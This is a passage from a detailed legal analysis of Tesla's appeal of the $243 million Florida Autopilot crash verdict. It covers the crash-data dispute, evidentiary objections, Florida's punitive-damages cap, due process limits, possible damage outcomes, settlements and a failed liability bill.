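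Tesla asked for a mistrial or a corrective instruction to the jury. Bloom refused both and let the plaintiffs argue in closing that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. The idea is that a company would hide data only if it thought the data was damaging.

Tesla objected that its state of mind was irrelevant to strict liability, and that nothing it did after the crash could have made the car defective. Concealment could still suggest that Tesla believed the data revealed a defect, but only if Tesla hid the data deliberately, and Bloom had already found insufficient evidence of that. Her finding did not bind the jury. In his opening statement for Tesla, Smith said of the data, "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did."

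Tesla said the accusations of a cover-up had tainted the whole trial. It cited an interview in which Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' expert, said she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of the cover-up. An unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking also told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly. Neither Cummings nor the unnamed person was on the jury, so both were speculating. Tesla's complaint is strongest against the $200 million punitive award, because Tesla says the jurors received no instruction to disregard the data when deciding on punishment.

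Bloom rejected Tesla's motion in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She said the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

### The "willful" violations in another Florida case

In October 2025, in a different lawsuit, Florida state judge Michael Robinson found that Tesla had wilfully disobeyed orders to hand over evidence. That case was about a Model 3 that hit two trees and caught fire near Coral Gables in September 2021, killing Nicholas Garcia and Jazmin Alcala. The dispute was over records of tests in which Tesla simulated impacts to the underside of its cars, not a snapshot package.

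CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Sanctions Tesla For Discovery Violations In Wrongful Death Lawsuit* quotes the order at length. Tesla's lawyers said they had produced all the test reports in 2023, but the company produced 8,100 pages of reports in March 2025 and another 123,000 pages of test documents in July. Robinson found that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of two orders from 2023. He ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' related legal fees and costs, and warned of harsher penalties if it continued.

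The two cases are easy to confuse because both involve fatal crashes in South Florida, and news reports mention them together. CleanTechnica also wrongly says the Key Largo crash killed two people. CleanTechnica dates Robinson's order to 23 October and Electrek dates it to 24 October. Either way, the order came almost three months after the Miami verdict, so the finding could not have influenced that jury.

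## Can the verdict survive Tesla's appeal?

The $200 million in punitive damages is the part of the verdict most likely to be reduced or overturned. Tesla can challenge it under a Florida statute, a recent state appeals court ruling and the US Constitution, and a win on any of them would cut what Tesla owes by tens of millions of dollars. The finding that Tesla was partly to blame is harder to overturn, because the appeals court must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs.

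In a motion on 29 August 2025, Tesla asked Judge Bloom to enter judgment in its favour, order a new trial, or at least reduce the damages. Bloom refused in February 2026, finding the trial evidence more than sufficient. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where its supporters filed briefs on 9 July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

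### Could Tesla escape liability altogether?

Tesla will owe nothing if the Eleventh Circuit decides that no reasonable jury could have found for the plaintiffs. To get that ruling, Tesla mainly argues that the testimony of the plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, was speculation and should be excluded. In *Weisgram v. Marley* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an appeals court can discard expert evidence that the jury should not have heard and enter judgment for the defendant if the remaining evidence is insufficient to support the verdict.

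Bloom considered Tesla's objections to both experts before the trial and let them testify. Appeals courts give trial judges wide latitude on such decisions. The plaintiffs also had evidence that did not depend on the experts, including the car's logs, Tesla's manual and McGee's account of what he expected Autopilot to do.

Tesla has an easier path to a new trial. The plaintiffs gave the jury four theories, three alleging design defects and one alleging inadequate warnings. Tesla cites Eleventh Circuit decisions under which a verdict must be set aside if even one theory lacked sufficient evidence and nobody can tell which theory the jury relied on. The braking theory is therefore a risk for the plaintiffs, whose experts struggled to support it. Marquette University Law School commented that the verdict suggests the jury accepted the geofencing and monitoring theories, but a guess about the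 jury's reasoning may not be enough to save the verdict. The plaintiffs' best reply may be that the three alleged design defects were different ways of proving a single claim.

A new trial would put everything back in play, including Tesla's share of the fault and the size of the damages.

### Musk's statements and the other crashes

Tesla also wants a new trial because of evidence it says the jury should not have heard. Besides the dispute over the crash data, it objects to Elon Musk's statements and to evidence about other crashes.

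Tesla says the plaintiffs repeatedly ignored Bloom's ban on Musk's statements about future cars. Its motion says that in their closing argument they described a company-wide misinformation campaign and urged the jury to give Tesla a wake-up call through punitive damages. Bloom had already ruled at the close of the evidence that the statements could not support punitive damages, because McGee had never heard them. Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that Bloom had also called the plaintiffs "misleading" and "manipulative" in a pretrial ruling for taking statements out of context.

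Tesla overstates its case when it says none of Musk's statements related to the alleged defects. His 2016 remark about radar, for example, was about braking for obstacles. Tesla has a stronger complaint about how the plaintiffs used the statements in closing arguments.

The rule on other crashes is strict. In the Eleventh Circuit, plaintiffs can use earlier accidents only if they were "substantially similar" to the one on trial, because jurors may otherwise treat a pile of accidents as proof of a defect. The plaintiffs offered three groups:

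- **Three recent crashes.** Bloom admitted them as similar enough. Tesla says none of those drivers was looking for a dropped phone.
- **Eight crashes that Tesla had acknowledged before the trial.** Each involved an inattentive driver with Autosteer on shortly before a collision. Bloom first excluded them, then let them in because Tesla's own admissions had established them as facts.
- **Crashes in the NHTSA reports.** Bloom first excluded these too, then applied a "more relaxed" test because the plaintiffs were using them only to show what Tesla knew.

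Tesla's strongest objection to the evidence seems to be the one about the eight crashes, because Bloom admitted them despite finding that the plaintiffs had not shown they were similar. On the NHTSA reports, Tesla argues that the Eleventh Circuit has never relaxed the test for proving knowledge, and that Bloom relied on decisions from other circuits and on cases about what parties must disclose rather than what a jury may hear.

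Even so, an error leads to a new trial only if it probably had a substantial influence on the verdict. Bloom told the jurors not to infer that a defect had caused the other crashes or that their circumstances were similar. Tesla replies that the plaintiffs still sought punitive damages by arguing that the company had ignored a string of similar accidents. Tesla also asks the court to consider the errors together. This helps its case because the crash data, Musk's statements and the other crashes all encouraged the jury to see Tesla as a company that deserved punishment.

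### Does Florida law allow any punitive damages here?

Florida's statute allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and it defines both strictly. Intentional misconduct means the defendant knew its conduct was wrong and very likely to injure someone, and went ahead anyway. Gross negligence means conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard for people's lives, safety or rights. The Florida Supreme Court has compared the necessary recklessness to that of manslaughter. In *Chrysler v. Wolmer* (1986), it rejected punitive damages over the design of a fuel tank, partly because the car had passed a federal safety test.

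The plaintiffs relied on how Tesla developed Autopilot and how it responded to crashes. They said testimony from a Tesla representative, Akshay Phatak, showed that the company had not studied whether drivers would comply with the system's demands or how quickly they could react. Tesla answered that Phatak had also described studies of drivers' awareness, and that it had introduced the strikeout rule in August 2016 to keep drivers attentive. But McGee's record shows how easily a driver could get around that rule. The rule shows that Tesla took the risk seriously enough to act. It is much less clear whether leaving such an easy way around it was gross negligence or a poor design decision.

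The most serious threat to the award is *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision by a Florida appeals court. Stephen Banner died north of Miami in 2019 when his Model 3 drove under the trailer of a truck that had turned onto the road. In 2023, Jin and Levine reported for Reuters, Judge Reid Scott ruled that the plaintiff could seek punitive damages from Tesla for intentional misconduct and gross negligence. The appeals court reversed that ruling. It reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards, that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse, and that Florida could not punish the company for leaving out technology that did not exist and that it had never advertised.

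A federal court applying Florida law must follow the state's appeals courts unless it has a persuasive reason to think the Florida Supreme Court would disagree. As in Benavides, Banner's side argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to monitor drivers, advertised more honestly and given better warnings.

Bloom distinguished *Banner* in her summary judgment ruling. She said *Banner* concerned whether a plaintiff could add a claim for punitive damages, not whether trial evidence supported one. She also said the *Banner* court did not appear to have evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other manufacturers had avoided it, or that Tesla could have fixed it.

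Her first reason is weak, because Banner's side asked to add the claim after the parties had exchanged evidence, and a plaintiff has to show less to add a claim than to win one. Her second reason is better, but it holds only if the evidence in the two cases really differs. The plaintiffs can point to the Cadillac's geofencing and to Tesla's own record of McGee's strikeouts. Tesla says that by the end of the trial, much of what once set this case apart could no longer support punitive damages. Bloom had ruled out using the federal crash investigators' conclusions, the data dispute and Musk's statements for that purpose. That left Tesla's development of Autopilot and its response to earlier crashes, which is close to what the *Banner* court rejected.

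The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise legal group, asks the Eleventh Circuit to go further and bar punitive damages in strict-liability cases if the manufacturer met industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than somebody else. Any one of these would defeat the award. Florida law does not clearly support such firm rules. In a federal decision that the foundation cites, the court treated compliance with industry standards as evidence against punitive damages, but not as decisive on its own.

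Tesla had asked Bloom to tell the jurors that compliance with industry standards rules out punitive damages, and she declined. Here too, Tesla argues as a fallback that it deserves a new trial if her refusal was a mistake.

### How large could the punitive award be?

Even if the plaintiffs can keep some punitive damages, a Florida statute limits them to three times "the amount of compensatory damages awarded to each claimant entitled thereto". The two sides disagree about whether that amount is the full $129 million or Tesla's $42.57 million share. Using the full amount, the limit would be $387 million, so the $200 million punitive award would stand. Using Tesla's share, it would be $127.71 million, which would reduce the total Tesla owes to about $170 million.

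Bloom used the $129 million, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Tesla says the wording supports the smaller figure because the court's judgment, not the verdict form, awards the money, and under the judgment the plaintiffs are "entitled" only to 33%. It adds that the other reading could lead to absurd results, since a defendant who was 1% to blame for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages, 300 times as much.

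Tesla and its supporters also rely on *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2023). The jury valued the loss at $300,000, found the tobacco company half to blame and added $16 million in punitive damages. The Florida Supreme Court found the punitive award excessive compared with the company's $150,000 share. The Washington Legal Foundation says this effectively settles the question, but Tesla acknowledges in its own motion that the court did not expressly decide how to read the cap. Using the full $300,000 would have made no practical difference, because $16 million was about 53 times that figure and 107 times the company's share. The decision is good evidence of how Florida's highest court would approach the question, but the plaintiffs can still argue for a different reading. The Eleventh Circuit could also ask the Florida Supreme Court to answer the question.

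The parties reportedly agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla does not cite such an agreement when it argues about the cap, although doing so would have helped its case. It says instead that the plaintiffs gave up the chance to prove that a higher cap applied. Florida allows one when a defendant knowingly sells something unreasonably dangerous purely for financial gain, and the Washington Legal Foundation cites a hearing at which the plaintiffs waived that exception. The waiver sets the multiple at three but leaves open which amount of compensatory damages it applies to.

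The Constitution could require a larger cut. Under the Due Process Clause, courts judge whether punitive damages are grossly excessive by considering how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that when compensatory damages are substantial, punitive damages "perhaps only equal" to them can be the most due process allows. Limiting the punitive damages to the amount of Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would leave a total of about $85 million.

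The word "perhaps" matters, and the result again depends on which compensatory figure the court uses. The punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share but 1.55 times the full $129 million. Other federal appeals courts have compared punitive damages with the defendant's share, while the Eleventh Circuit has assumed that approach without deciding whether it is right. A one-to-one limit based on the full amount would allow $129 million in punitive damages, about the same as Tesla's version of the Florida cap.

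Tesla says its conduct was not reprehensible at all. That will be hard to maintain if the finding of gross negligence survives, since disregard for safety is one of the things courts look for and the crash killed someone. Tesla also compares the $200 million with the $21,000 maximum fine for a single car that breaks federal safety law, a ratio of roughly 9,500 to one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce mentions a figure that Tesla's motion leaves out, a maximum of $105 million for a related series of violations. Tesla would object that the jury could punish it only for McGee's car, but the larger figure makes its comparison seem less persuasive.

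The plaintiffs' closing argument could also hurt them on appeal. They told the jury that Tesla's net worth of about $77 billion came to $33.7 million for each day since the crash, and called $236 million, or seven days at that rate, a rounding error. The Supreme Court has said that a defendant's wealth cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional award.

### Were the compensatory damages too high?

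Tesla separately asked Bloom to reduce the compensatory damages from $129 million to $69 million. The awards would fall to $15 million for Angulo and $30 million for Benavides Leon's mother, while Benavides Leon's father would get the same amount as before. Tesla argued that Angulo can still walk and drive, and that Florida courts had approved much less for worse injuries. For example, it cited an award worth $13.5 million in today's money to a plane crash victim who lost bladder and bowel control and would eventually be unable to walk unaided.

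The jury also awarded the plaintiffs $20 million more in compensatory damages than they had requested, which Tesla cites as a sign that emotion influenced the verdict. If the court agreed with Tesla only on that point, it could reduce those damages to the $109 million the plaintiffs sought, and Tesla's share would be about $36 million.

Any cut to the compensatory damages would also lower a limit on punitive damages based on Tesla's share of them. The table shows the main combinations in millions of dollars, before interest and legal fees. It uses exactly 33% for Tesla's share, whereas Tesla's motion rounds some figures up.

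| Result of the appeal | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | 42.57 | 200.00 | 242.57 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | 42.57 | 127.71 | 170.28 |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | 42.57 | 42.57 | 85.14 |
| No punitive damages | 42.57 | 0 | 42.57 |
| Losses cut to $69 million, three-times cap | 22.77 | 68.31 | 91.08 |
| Losses cut to $69 million, one-to-one limit | 22.77 | 22.77 | 45.54 |
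| Losses cut to $69 million, no punitive damages | 22.77 | 0 | 22.77 |
| Judgment for Tesla | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Would the verdict discourage safer cars?

Tesla's supporters argue that the verdict will lead to more deaths. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, joined by an insurers' association and two other groups, calls it an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs claimed that a car with Autopilot needs geofencing or a camera on the driver, but not that every car does. Tesla could therefore have reduced its legal risk by offering no driver assistance at all. The coalition also warns that, because technology improves so quickly, jurors may judge an old car by the features they are used to now.

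The Washington Legal Foundation adds that almost any safety feature, including seat belts and airbags, might make some drivers less careful. It cites a National Safety Council article that links driver-assistance systems to fewer crashes and insurance claims.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, and his counterparts in Alabama and Georgia filed a brief together. They asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the three-times cap, and argued that excessive punitive damages deter useful inventions, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting. About three weeks before the filing, Uthmeier's fundraising committee had accepted $25,000 from a political committee linked to the Southern Group, one of Tesla's lobbying firms in Florida. Jason Garcia, the journalist who first reported the timing, cautioned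 that the firm has many clients and that nobody can tie the donation to Tesla.

The plaintiffs reject the premise that Autopilot was a safety feature. After Bloom's February ruling, their lawyer Adam Boumel said that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had released it "before it was ready and before it was safe", Insurance Journal reported. At the trial, the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot made drivers complacent.

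The deterrence argument is strongest for the braking theory, because no car in 2019 could reliably do what the plaintiffs wanted and a cautious manufacturer might respond by offering less. It is much weaker for geofencing, because Tesla could have blocked Autosteer on Card Sound Road and kept it on the highways it was designed for. Evidence that driver assistance in general reduces crashes does not show that steering assistance is safer on a road with cross traffic. Liability also gives companies a reason to close gaps they already know about, such as the trick of shifting into Park. The size of the punitive award is a separate concern, because a company can plan for a predictable cost more easily than for a jury's decision to punish it.

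### Settlements and a failed bill

Tesla's refusal of a $60 million settlement offer could still increase what it owes. The plaintiffs made the offer on 30 May 2025 and say Florida law entitles them to legal fees from that date, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Rejected $60M Settlement Before Losing $243M Autopilot Verdict* (2025). If the court capped the punitive damages, or even limited them to Tesla's share, Tesla would still owe more than $60 million unless the court also cut the compensatory damages.

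Tesla has since settled other cases, including the one over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire truck at about 70 mph on a California highway in February 2023 with Autopilot on. His brother Caleb was badly injured. Singleton Schreiber, which also acted in the Key Largo case, represented the plaintiffs. In May 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed information, but he let the family pursue a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation based on the name Autopilot and Musk's statements. The terms of the September 2026 settlement are confidential, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The article attributes the settlement to Chhabria's ruling but cites no source for this, and the ruling was by then more than a year old. In June 2026, Tesla had also settled a case over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving,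 its more advanced driver-assistance system.

Florida Senate Bill 1616, introduced by Senator Tom Leek, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in certain circumstances. It died in the Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026, 凤凰网 reported, but legislators can introduce it again in a later session.
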